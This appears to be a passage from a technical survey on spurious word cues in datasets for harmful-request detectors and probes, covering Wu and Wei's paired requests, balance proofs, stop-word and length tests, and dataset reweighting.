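| Training items | Original test items | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same number of training items, including revisions lowered scores by about 4 points on the original test but raised them by 20 on revised premises. Training on sixty times as many originals did not make up the difference on revised premises. However, the revised test items came from the same editing exercise as the revised training items, so some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits.

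Kaushik and colleagues also trained models to distinguish originals from revisions, which shows whether editing leaves recognisable traces. If every harmful text in a safety dataset were an original and every harmless one a revision, any such traces would reveal the label. Wu and Wei reduced this risk by having Claude write both requests in each pair, using the original harmful request only as a starting point.

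### Why equal word counts defeat a linear classifier

Suppose a dataset has M harmful and M harmless texts, and every word has the same average count in both classes. Logistic regression on those counts will then score at chance. To see why, let y be 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The rate at which the loss L changes with the weight of word w is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_w} = \sum_d \left(P(\text{harmful}\mid d) - y_d\right)x_{w,d} + \lambda\beta_w$$

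When all the weights and the constant b are zero, the classifier gives every text a probability of 1/2. Each harmful text then contributes −x/2 to the sum, each harmless text contributes x/2, and the penalty contributes nothing. This leaves

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_w}\right|_{0} = -\frac{M}{2}\left(\bar{x}_{w,\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{w,\text{harmless}}\right)$$

If a word is more common in harmful texts, this slope is negative, so the classifier can reduce the loss by giving the word a positive weight. If the averages are equal for every word, all the slopes are zero. The slope for b is also zero because the classes are the same size.

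The loss is convex, so a point where every slope is zero is its lowest point, and the penalty ensures that there is only one. The best classifier has zero weights and gives every text a probability of 1/2, including texts it has never seen. All the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Naive Bayes also fails, because a word with the same total count in both classes gets a weight of log 1, which is zero.

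The proof applies only to the features the classifier uses, so if the classifier also counts word pairs, those counts need to balance too. TF-IDF multipliers preserve the balance because they are the same for both classes, but scikit-learn's rescaling of each text can disturb it. If the harmless twins tend to be longer, their words get smaller values after rescaling, even when the raw counts match.

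Words must also be balanced between harmful and harmless examples within the training folds. A word that appears in both examples of a pair stays balanced as long as pairs are kept together. If "never" is balanced only because it appears in one harmful request and an unrelated harmless one, a random split can separate the two, although the resulting imbalance tends to be proportionally small in a large dataset.

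Combinations of words can still separate the classes, as in this made-up example:

| Request | Label |
|---|---|
| How do I get him to start taking insulin? | harmless |
| How do I get him to stop taking heroin? | harmless |
| How do I get him to stop taking insulin? | harmful |
| How do I get him to start taking heroin? | harmful |

Every word occurs equally often under each label, and so does every pair of adjacent words, such as "stop taking" and "taking insulin". Logistic regression on words and pairs would give each request a 1/2 probability of being harmful. A neural network could learn which combinations are harmful, and here it should, because the meaning depends on the combination. A word-only classifier would also miss a meaningless combination, like the code words of Feng and colleagues.

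### How Wu and Wei balanced half a million pairs

Wu and Wei built 520,000 pairs from 183,660 distinct harmful requests in 31 public red-team sources. They told Claude to write each harmful request as a real person would type it and to "never announce the crime". The other request in each pair had to be "genuinely harmless" when read alone, while keeping the harmful request's form and as many of its words as possible.

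The program that monitored the writing tracked every word except a short list of function words. For each word, it counted the pairs that had the word only in the harmful request and subtracted the number that had it only in the harmless request. Wu and Wei call the difference the word's debt. When a debt reached 30 pairs in either direction, the program listed the word so that later pairs could use it in the other type of request. It updated the lists every 60 seconds. Wu and Wei later added a count for pairs of words, with a threshold of 20.

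If no request repeats a word, the slope in the proof at zero weights is minus half the word's debt, because a pair with the word in both requests cancels out. If every debt were zero, a classifier using those words would have nothing to learn.

Sometimes Claude kept a word in both requests, which Wu and Wei call a mirrored pair. For example, one request asks how to hold a worker to a debt that she can never pay off, and the other asks how to help her out of it. In another pair, people want to get cash from an account that they "do not own" or "jointly own". A mirrored pair adds one occurrence of the word to each class, which makes the word less predictive but doesn't reduce the difference between its counts in the two classes. Reducing that difference requires a pair with the word only on the side where it is less common. In one such pair for "own", a harmful request about banknote paper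 mentions someone "printing their own", while the other request mentions stage money.

The count did not keep the debts anywhere near 30, as the earlier figures for "never" and "own" showed. The examples suggest that "own" was hard to control because the easiest way to make a question about theft harmless is to make the property belong to the person asking. In one pair, a question about scanning one item at a self-checkout and bagging five becomes harmless when the five items are bags "of your own".

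Wu and Wei then edited about half of the one-sided pairs for the six most unbalanced word families: "own", "published", "explaining", "properly", "never" and "invented". Each edit deleted the word, replaced it or put it in both requests, without changing the label. The next table shows the effect on the two words they give figures for, and the AUROC each word would achieve alone.

| Word | More common in | Debt before | Debt after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
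|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| own | harmless requests | 14,815 | 5,988 | 0.514 | 0.506 |
| never | harmful requests | 13,896 | 7,377 | 0.513 | 0.507 |

The condition in the proof therefore holds only approximately. Many weak word cues can add up, so the finished dataset still needs to be checked with a bag-of-words classifier.

The pairs are also less minimal than the banknote example suggests. The median pair changes seven words, and only 15% change three or fewer. In one pair, the harmful request is for a story in which an owner starves a dog to punish it for soiling the floor. In the harmless version, the owner works out why the dog does this and fixes its routine. "Starves" is good evidence of harm in the first request, but a detector could get this pair right from that word alone.

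Pairs made from the same original request may also appear in both the training and test data, because Wu and Wei split the dataset by pair and there are nearly three pairs for every request. This overlap is less serious than in an unpaired dataset because a shared topic does not reveal the label, but it could still help a detector that remembered the phrases Claude used to make a topic harmful or harmless.

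### Keeping the text and changing the rule

Wu and Wei's policy-violation dataset makes pairs by showing the same text with two different policy clauses, so no second text has to be written. Each example is labeled by whether the text violates the clause. For example, one text contains a question about hacking into an ex-partner's social media account and a model's answer. The label is "violation" when the clause concerns cybercrime and "no violation" when it concerns physical harm.

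The dataset contains 164,516 texts from four public moderation datasets, each with its own system of 13 to 19 policy categories. For every category that a text violates, Wu and Wei paired the matching clause with a clause the text does not violate from the same system. They used each clause in all its official wordings and in one paraphrase written by a language model.

This exactly balances every word in the text, including words like "bomb" that really are related to harm. The text adds the same amount to a linear classifier's score in both examples, so only the clause can make the scores differ. The classifier cannot detect whether a particular text and clause match, so at best it can learn that some clauses are violated more often than others.

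That could still be a useful cue. If the clause about violence appears in 40% of the violating examples and 10% of the others, its presence alone gives an AUROC of 0.65. Making each clause equally common under both labels would remove the cue, but Wu and Wei do not describe doing this. Their multiple wordings make it harder for a detector to memorise exact phrases, but do not change how often each kind of violation appears under each label.

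The labels are another weakness. For two of the sources, Wu and Wei used a clause only if either most annotators thought the text violated it or none did. For PKU-SafeRLHF, which supplies 45% of the examples, a "no violation" label means only that the dataset did not list the category. An answer about hacking someone's account might also violate a privacy rule, even if the annotators did not list privacy. Wu and Wei suspect these labels are noisier than those in their other datasets.

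The table below shows how many labels a probe on Qwen2.5-7B needed to reach three AUROC levels on three of their datasets.

| Dataset | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 96 | 920 | 19,000 |
| Policy violations | 2,600 | 220,000 | not reached with a million |
| True and false statements | 6,200 | not reached with a million | not reached with a million |

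The paired requests are harder to learn than many of the public datasets, as expected if Wu and Wei weakened the word cues. They are still much easier to learn than the policy violations, perhaps because some cues remain. The language model may also represent the harm of a request more clearly than whether a text matches a rule.

The policy dataset is suitable for training a guard model that receives its rules with each text. It is less suitable for training a general detector of harmful messages, because most of its texts are harmful under some rule, whatever their label.

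### Training on the difference within a pair

Standard training treats the two members of a pair as separate examples. *The Illusion of Intent* found that probes failed when their most predictive words were missing, and it proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, a method that uses the pairing. In a pilot study, the method was substantially more robust than standard probes on pairs of benign and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary. The paper calls the study preliminary, so the method needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

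A common form of contrastive training rewards a detector for giving the harmful member of each pair a higher score than its twin. If f is the detector's score, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln\left(1 + e^{-\left(f(\text{harmful}) - f(\text{harmless})\right)}\right)$$

If f is a weighted sum of word counts, the words the twins share cancel in the subtraction, so the detector cannot reduce the loss by learning that some topics are more often harmful. But when all weights are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to a word's weight is still minus half the word's debt, as in ordinary logistic regression. Contrastive training therefore cannot make up for badly balanced pairs. If "own" appears mostly in harmless requests, the detector will learn that cue too.

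A classifier that does well on same-vocabulary prompts should also be tested on prompts from another source. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

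Another check is to change the deciding word in each pair. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested 16 language models on matched harmful and safe sentences, then replaced the negation word with a meaningless marker. Scores fell for models whose internal representations distinguished harmful from safe statements well, but not for models that lacked reliable representations of the difference. If a detector separates "you should report it" from "you should not report it" just as well after "not" is replaced with a meaningless marker, it may be responding to the presence of an extra word rather than its meaning.

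### Artificial text and incomplete edits

Few people ask which printer makes passable stage money. Harmless twins like this one help test a detector near the boundary between harmful and harmless, but they are a poor sample of ordinary harmless messages, most of which do not resemble harmful requests. The harmful requests are artificial too. Claude wrote them from its own idea of how people type, and real users do sometimes state the crime openly.

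Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They generated looser rewrites that resembled the original but varied more in language. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar sources, in some settings more than adding human-written edits did. But each extra change is another chance for a writer's habits to reveal the label, so a developer who allows larger edits has to check the balance of words more carefully.

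Small edits can also teach a detector to ignore legitimate evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) models this by dividing a text's features into robust ones, which should affect the label, and spurious ones, which should not. An ideal edit changes only the robust features, but writers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of them.

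If Claude always made a request harmless by changing the object, as with the banknotes, and never by changing the action, the verbs would be perfectly balanced. The balance proof shows that a linear classifier would then give them no weight, even though "poison" and "feed" have very different implications. Varying which part of the request changes helps to avoid this.

Even with varied edits, a perfectly balanced dataset doesn't show how much more common "bomb" is in harmful messages than in harmless ones, so a developer might train on a mixture of pairs and labelled messages from the service where the detector will run. If only ordinary harmless messages are available, adding them to the training data would be risky because the detector could learn to recognise their style. It would be safer to keep them for testing and setting the threshold.

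### Doubtful labels and the cost of checking them

A pair is useful only if one request is actually harmful and the other is actually harmless. One of Wu and Wei's harmful requests is for a chant calling liberal men soft, to shout outside a public meeting. Many readers would call that rude but not harmful. The "stage money" request is meant to be harmless but might not be, since a counterfeiter could easily use it as a cover story.

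Wu and Wei had a model judge each request separately. It disagreed with or was unsure about a label in about 27,500 pairs (5.26%), most of which involved harmful requests that seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept all of these pairs, arguing that a harmful request with one noun changed is still harmful, but that reasoning doesn't apply to requests that were too mild to begin with.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is stricter and much smaller, with 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set keeps the underlying task fixed and changes the user's apparent intent from benign to ambiguous to malicious. *OpenSafeIntent* used a model to check the intent of every prompt, revised the prompts that failed, and discarded any set that still failed. This gives cleaner labels but may remove difficult cases that a detector will encounter in use.

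A short calculation shows how much the doubtful labels could matter. If 5.26% of the harmful requests were really harmless and indistinguishable from the twins, the highest AUROC that a detector could reach by recognising harm would be

$$0.9474 \times 1 + 0.0526 \times 0.5 \approx 0.97$$

Yet the formula that Wu and Wei fitted to their results gives an AUROC of about 0.99 for a probe on their largest language model, which has 72 billion parameters. The probe must therefore rank many of the doubtful requests above typical harmless ones. These requests may be mildly harmful while their twins are harmless, or the probe may be detecting a habit in Claude's writing that marks the harmful side. People could investigate by labelling a sample of the flagged requests without seeing the twins.

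Writing half a million pairs by hand at two minutes each would take one person nearly ten years of full-time work, so Wu and Wei used a language model. A test set can be much smaller. At ten minutes a pair, including a second person's check of both labels, 500 pairs would take about two working weeks.

### Cues created by the writing rules

Some of the rules that Wu and Wei used to remove obvious cues could have created new ones. Their program rejected any pair whose harmful request contained a word such as "fake", "hack", "illegal", "scam" or "steal". It also rejected any pair whose harmless request contained a word or phrase such as "quietly" or "without getting caught".

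These restrictions apply only to harmful requests. "Steal" can still appear in a harmless request about preventing theft, but never in a harmful one, so it becomes a perfect sign of harmlessness. If it appeared in 400 harmless requests, its z-statistic would be 20. The running count would list the word as needed in harmful requests, but the program would reject every pair that used it there. There may be few harmless requests containing the word, because the twins share most of their words with harmful requests, where it is already banned. Banning each word from both sides, or from neither, would prevent the problem.

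The program also ignored function words, so it could miss cues in sentence form like those that Wang and colleagues' probes relied on. For example, when Claude turns a harmful request into a harmless one, it may often ask why something happens instead of how to do it. The program would not have detected this pattern if "why" and "how" were on its list of ignored words.

Other cues come from the ways Claude tends to make a request harmless. "Explaining" and "published" were among the six most unbalanced word families, perhaps because explaining a subject or using published information is an easy substitute for causing harm. After the six worst families are corrected, Claude could still show the same habit in other words, such as "describing" or "official". Refitting the word-only classifier after each round of edits would help find these words. Using several writers, with different instructions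 for how to make a request harmless, would make any one habit less predictive.

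## What still separates the classes after single words are balanced

A single-word filter balances how often each word occurs under each label. The two classes can still differ in word order, phrases, length, punctuation, layout, topic, tone and source, and a detector that processes the whole text can learn any of these. An auditor can test for most of these differences as they would for words, by training a simple classifier on one property, scoring it on held-out groups of texts and comparing the score with chance.

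| Difference | Cheap test | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Predict the label from the number of words alone | One class is longer, or varies more in length |
| Sentence form | Train on stop words alone, in shuffled order | The classes differ in questions, commands or register |
| Punctuation and layout | Replace every word with the same mark and train on what remains | Formatting gives away the label |
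| Phrases | Add word pairs to the single-word classifier | If the score rises, phrases or negations matter |
| Longer-range word order | Train a neural classifier on normal and shuffled texts | If normal texts score higher, order matters |
| Topic | Train on some topics and test on others | If the score falls, the classifier relied on topic |
| Tone | Have a language model rate the tone, then predict the label from the ratings | One class is angrier, politer or more formal |
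| Metadata | Train on fields such as date or category, without the text | The way people collected the data fixed the label |
| Source | Predict the label from the source alone, then test whether the text reveals the source | Recognising the source is a shortcut |

Text length can still reveal the label when every word has the same average count in both classes. A text's length is the sum of its word counts, so the average lengths must match, but the lengths can still be distributed differently. Suppose every harmful text has 50 words, while half of the harmless texts have 10 words and the other half have 90. Both classes average 50 words, and ranking the texts by length gives an AUROC of 0.5. Yet the rule "harmful if between 30 and 70 words" labels every text correctly. The auditor should therefore test length with a classifier that can learn ranges, such as a small decision tree.

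The source test has two steps because a recognisable source is a problem only if sources differ in their mix of labels. Suppose source A supplies 900 harmful texts and 100 harmless ones, and source B supplies 300 harmful and 700 harmless. Guessing "harmful" every time is right 60% of the time, while guessing each source's more common label is right 80% of the time. A classifier that identifies the source of 95% of the texts, with mistakes unrelated to the label, can get 77% of the labels right by guessing from the source, without recognising any harm.

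As with single words, a high score does not prove that the property is spurious. Jailbreak prompts may be long because the attacker needs space to set up an elaborate story. The auditor can test whether a detector relies on length itself by adding irrelevant, harmless sentences to short prompts and checking whether the detector's verdicts change.

### Predicting labels from stop words

Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, ran the stop-word test on six datasets. They kept only the stop words in each text, shuffled them, and trained BERT on the result. Each dataset had two equally common labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

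| Dataset | Full text | Shuffled stop words |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Emotions in tweets | 98.4% | 57.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 66.9% | 63.1% |

BoolQ is the most worrying case. BERT's accuracy was 16.9 percentage points above guessing with the full question and passage, and 13.1 points above with stop words alone. A published accuracy of 67% on this dataset would be weak evidence that a model had understood the passage.

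Even shuffled stop words can have a causal connection with the label in the reviews, because standard stop-word lists contain "not", "no" and "very", and an unhappy customer has good reason to write "not". Liusie and colleagues argue that there is no such connection, which is too strong for this data. An auditor can rerun the test without negations and intensifiers to see how much of the score comes from words that carry no sentiment.

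They also tested models trained on full IMDB reviews on shuffled stop words. BERT got 57.7% right, and a model with the same design but no pretraining got 60.0%, so both had learned some of the stop-word pattern even though the full reviews contained much better evidence. The same test on tweets gave 50.0% and 50.5%, so the pattern did not carry over. The model without pretraining also did much worse than BERT on full tweets (59.1% against 71.2%). Its reliance on stop words may partly explain this, but pretraining helps in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much.

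### Near-perfect scores on a fake-news corpus

An audit from outside safety research shows how much can still separate the classes after an auditor removes the obvious cues. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular corpus of 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Many safety datasets also draw their classes from different sources.

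Each article has a subject field. The genuine articles use two subjects and the fake ones use six others, so a classifier that used only this field made no mistakes. Verma then trained logistic regression on TF-IDF values for the text's words and word pairs, and removed the word "Reuters", which appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma also removed 6,251 duplicates, which had caused 19% of the test articles to appear word for word in the training data.

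| Input | F1 | Change from uncleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 | +0.0065 |
| Uncleaned text | 0.9935 | |
| Text without duplicates | 0.9865 | −0.0070 |
| Text without Reuters tags | 0.9886 | −0.0049 |
| Text without either | 0.9814 | −0.0121 |
| Text without either, and without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words | 0.9263 | −0.0672 |

Removing both cues lowered F1 by only about 0.012. That slightly understates their importance, because scores this close to 1 have little room to fall, and the gap to a perfect score nearly tripled. Still, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases can't check facts, so it must be reaching an F1 of 0.98 by using something other than whether the text is true.

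Verma concludes that the remaining cue is a "register", a style of writing spread over many words. Deleting the 1,000 strongest words lowered performance only slightly, and training on only 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933. Some of the strongest words also fit this explanation. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video", "featured" and "getty" (from photo credits) pointed to websites. But the top twenty also include "obama", "hillary", "gop" and "minister", which suggest topics, so what Verma calls style is a mixture of house style and subject matter.

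To separate the two, Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The best word-based classifier's average precision, which measures how well it ranks fake articles above genuine ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Most of the signal therefore did not depend on the subject, which is consistent with a difference in house style. When the classifier was tested on later articles instead, its average precision was still 0.9964, presumably because publishers did not change their style within two years. A developer who tested a detector only on newer data from the same sources would have missed the problem.

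A larger model did worse on new subjects. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, ranked articles almost perfectly when the subjects matched those in training, but its average precision fell to 0.871 on new subjects. Its F1 fell to 0.26 on new subjects from 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects, so the usual development process would not have revealed the failure. On LIAR, a separate dataset of short political claims, every classifier's AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57. Some of that drop may be due to length, since LIAR's claims average 18 words and the articles about 415.

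As a control, Verma shuffled the labels at random and reran the whole procedure, which gave an AUROC of 0.497. A score well above 0.5 would have revealed a leak in the procedure.

### Balancing thousands of words together

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested whether balancing nearly all the common words in a dataset stops a model from learning word cues. They worked on natural language inference and on detecting duplicate questions, where no single word should reveal the label. They reweighted the training texts, choosing a weight qᵢ for each text i so that for every word w and each of the K labels y

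$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,w\in i,\;y_i=y} q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w\in i} q_i} = \frac{1}{K}$$

The weights must be positive and add up to 1, so they wrote each one as

$$q_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

and adjusted the numbers u to minimise the squared violations of the first equation. The procedure covered every word that occurred at least 100 times, which for SNLI meant 3,866 words.

The next table shows how much the label shares among texts containing a given word or word pair differ, on average, from those in the whole dataset. The word-pair figures are based on a random sample of 200 pairs per dataset. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora.

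| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The single-word gap on a fourth dataset, MultiNLI, was already small (0.022), and reweighting increased it to 0.084, so no models were trained on it.

To test whether trained models still relied on single words, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, excluding stop words. They compared accuracy on test items where such a word appeared with its usual label and items where it appeared with another. A model that ignored the words should do about equally well on both. They then calculated the probability that chance alone would favour the usual labels by so much. For RoBERTa models trained on SNLI, reweighting raised this probability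 from at most 2 in 10²³ to at most 3 in 10¹⁴, which is still overwhelming evidence of a difference. On QQP, it remained below 1 in 80,000. On QNLI, there was weak evidence of a difference before reweighting and none afterwards.

Pretraining was not the only cause of the bias. LSTMs, an older type of neural network, showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets when trained from scratch on the reweighted data. On QQP, the evidence was stronger than without reweighting.

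These probabilities depend on the number of test items as well as the size of the accuracy difference, so they do not measure how much bias remained. Items with unusual labels may also be harder for other reasons, and Serrano and colleagues point out that some could be of poor quality. For example, "favorite" usually goes with the neutral label in SNLI because a photo caption does not reveal what anyone likes best, so an item that pairs the word with another label may be a bad item.

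They offer two explanations for the remaining bias. One is that reweighting adds no variety. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other items. To balance that word alone, the 13 would need two-thirds of the total weight, so each would count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. By the formula used earlier, the effective sample size of all 2,381 items would then be about 29. A model can memorise the 13 sentences without learning how "nobody" works in other sentences.

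The other explanation is that word pairs became more predictive, and the models learned the single-word bias through them. The larger gaps in the table support this, but uneven weights would also produce larger gaps. If a word pair occurs in five texts and one of them has a much larger weight than the rest, that text's label mostly determines the pair's label share. Many of the new pair cues may therefore be noise that would not help a model on new texts.

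Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the data may not be enough to remove bias from models. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that reweighting existing texts is not enough. Writing new texts in which "nobody" appears without a contradiction would add the missing variety, but it could also introduce new cues.

### Why a detector uses features it does not need

One might hope that a probe would ignore length or style once harm alone was enough to predict the labels. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail even in ideal conditions. Their proof concerns classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes. A small made-up example shows the reason. Suppose that a language model's activations contain one number for harm and one for length:

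| Text | Harm | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Blatantly harmful | 3 | −1 |
| Mildly harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly suspicious but harmless | −1 | −1 |
| Plainly harmless | −3 | 1 |

Harm alone classifies all four correctly, and the nearest texts are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If the classifier gives harm and length equal weight, the distance of a harmful text from the boundary is

$$\frac{\text{harm}+\text{length}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

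which is 2/√2, or about 1.41, for both harmful texts. The harmless texts are equally far away on the other side. The gap is wider, so the classifier uses length even though this does not make it any more accurate on these texts. A new text that is mildly harmful but short, with values of 1 and −1, then lands exactly on the boundary. Length was a helpful cue only for the two borderline texts, but those texts determine where the boundary goes.

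Kumar and colleagues also tested methods meant to remove an unwanted feature from the activations. These methods first train a probe to find the feature, and that probe has the same problem of mixing in other features. One method removed more useful information as the correlation between the unwanted feature and the label grew, until the final classifier did no better than chance. Fomin's attempt to remove information about a prompt's source lowered average performance, perhaps for a similar reason.

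In a set of informal experiments, researchers measured which feature a classifier learns when two features both predict the label perfectly. For example, they trained classifiers on Spanish code and English prose, and tested them on Spanish prose and English code. They did this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, using the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. For each pair, they measured the average log-odds d that the classifier followed feature A instead of feature B on the new combinations. They found that one number per feature, its strength s, predicted the results well:

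$$d_{A,B} \approx s_A - s_B$$

If language had a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2, d would be 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of following language. Strengths estimated without a given pair still predicted that pair's winner 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models.

Language was among the strongest features. Harmfulness, lying and sycophancy were among the weakest, although harmfulness was relatively stronger in a larger model. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped fine-tuned models but had little effect on probes. If these results generalize, training on a dataset whose harmful texts were mostly in German would tend to produce a language detector, even if the developer had balanced the words within each language.

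The researchers rate the project slightly below the rigour of an interim research update. An AI system carried out most of the work to their designs, and they think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though they think the overall picture is probably right. The two features also coincided perfectly in the training data, whereas in most real datasets some texts have one without the other.

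### How far balancing can go

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing too little leaves spurious cues in a dataset, while balancing too much removes what the model should learn. It illustrates the first problem with a training set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so the set is balanced for single words. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then misclassify "not very good".

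Balancing word pairs would remove that cue, but longer phrases can mislead a model in the same way. If a developer balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, each complete text would appear equally often under every label, and a model would have nothing left to learn. In the earlier requests about insulin and heroin, for example, the combination of verb and drug decides the label. To balance that combination too, the developer would need half of the requests to make someone stop taking insulin to be harmless.

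Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious cues and still keep enough for a model to learn from. They doubt that such balancing is desirable, because readers need default assumptions when a text omits things. For example, people are usually, though not always, happy to receive a gift, and a model that had learned no connection between gifts and happiness would be worse at understanding ordinary sentences. Similarly, a detector needs a default response to a question about building a bomb when the user gives no context.

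One reply is that a developer does not have to balance everything. In the argument, "spurious" means any correlation that could ever mislead a model, which is how Gardner and colleagues treat single words. An auditor who balances only "whiskers" and similar words discards no useful knowledge about harm. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They make an exception for social biases, where developers may want to prevent a model from learning any default. That exception would cover the names of ethnic groups in hate-speech data.

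The argument is also weaker for test sets. A detector isn't trained on its test set, so balancing that set cannot remove the detector's learned association between bombs and danger. Balancing only prevents the detector from scoring well through that association alone.

Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change a word's meaning, and models that can decline to answer when the context is insufficient. The second idea would suit a service that can send doubtful messages to a human reviewer, but it requires a detector whose confidence is low when a message is ambiguous, which is hard to achieve. In their example, a sentiment classifier labelled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, though it could be praise or a complaint. A rule that sent only low-confidence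 cases to a reviewer would have missed it.

They also suggest prompting models, or training them on a few dozen examples, instead of training on large datasets, though they acknowledge that a language model may already have learned spurious correlations in pretraining.

Another option is to change the training method. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) limits how far training can move a language model's parameters or outputs from their original values, so that spurious words don't become associated with a label. In tests on sentiment and toxicity, the resulting classifiers did almost as well on out-of-distribution texts as on familiar ones. The method may be useful for guard models, but it is less useful for probes, because training a probe leaves the language model unchanged.
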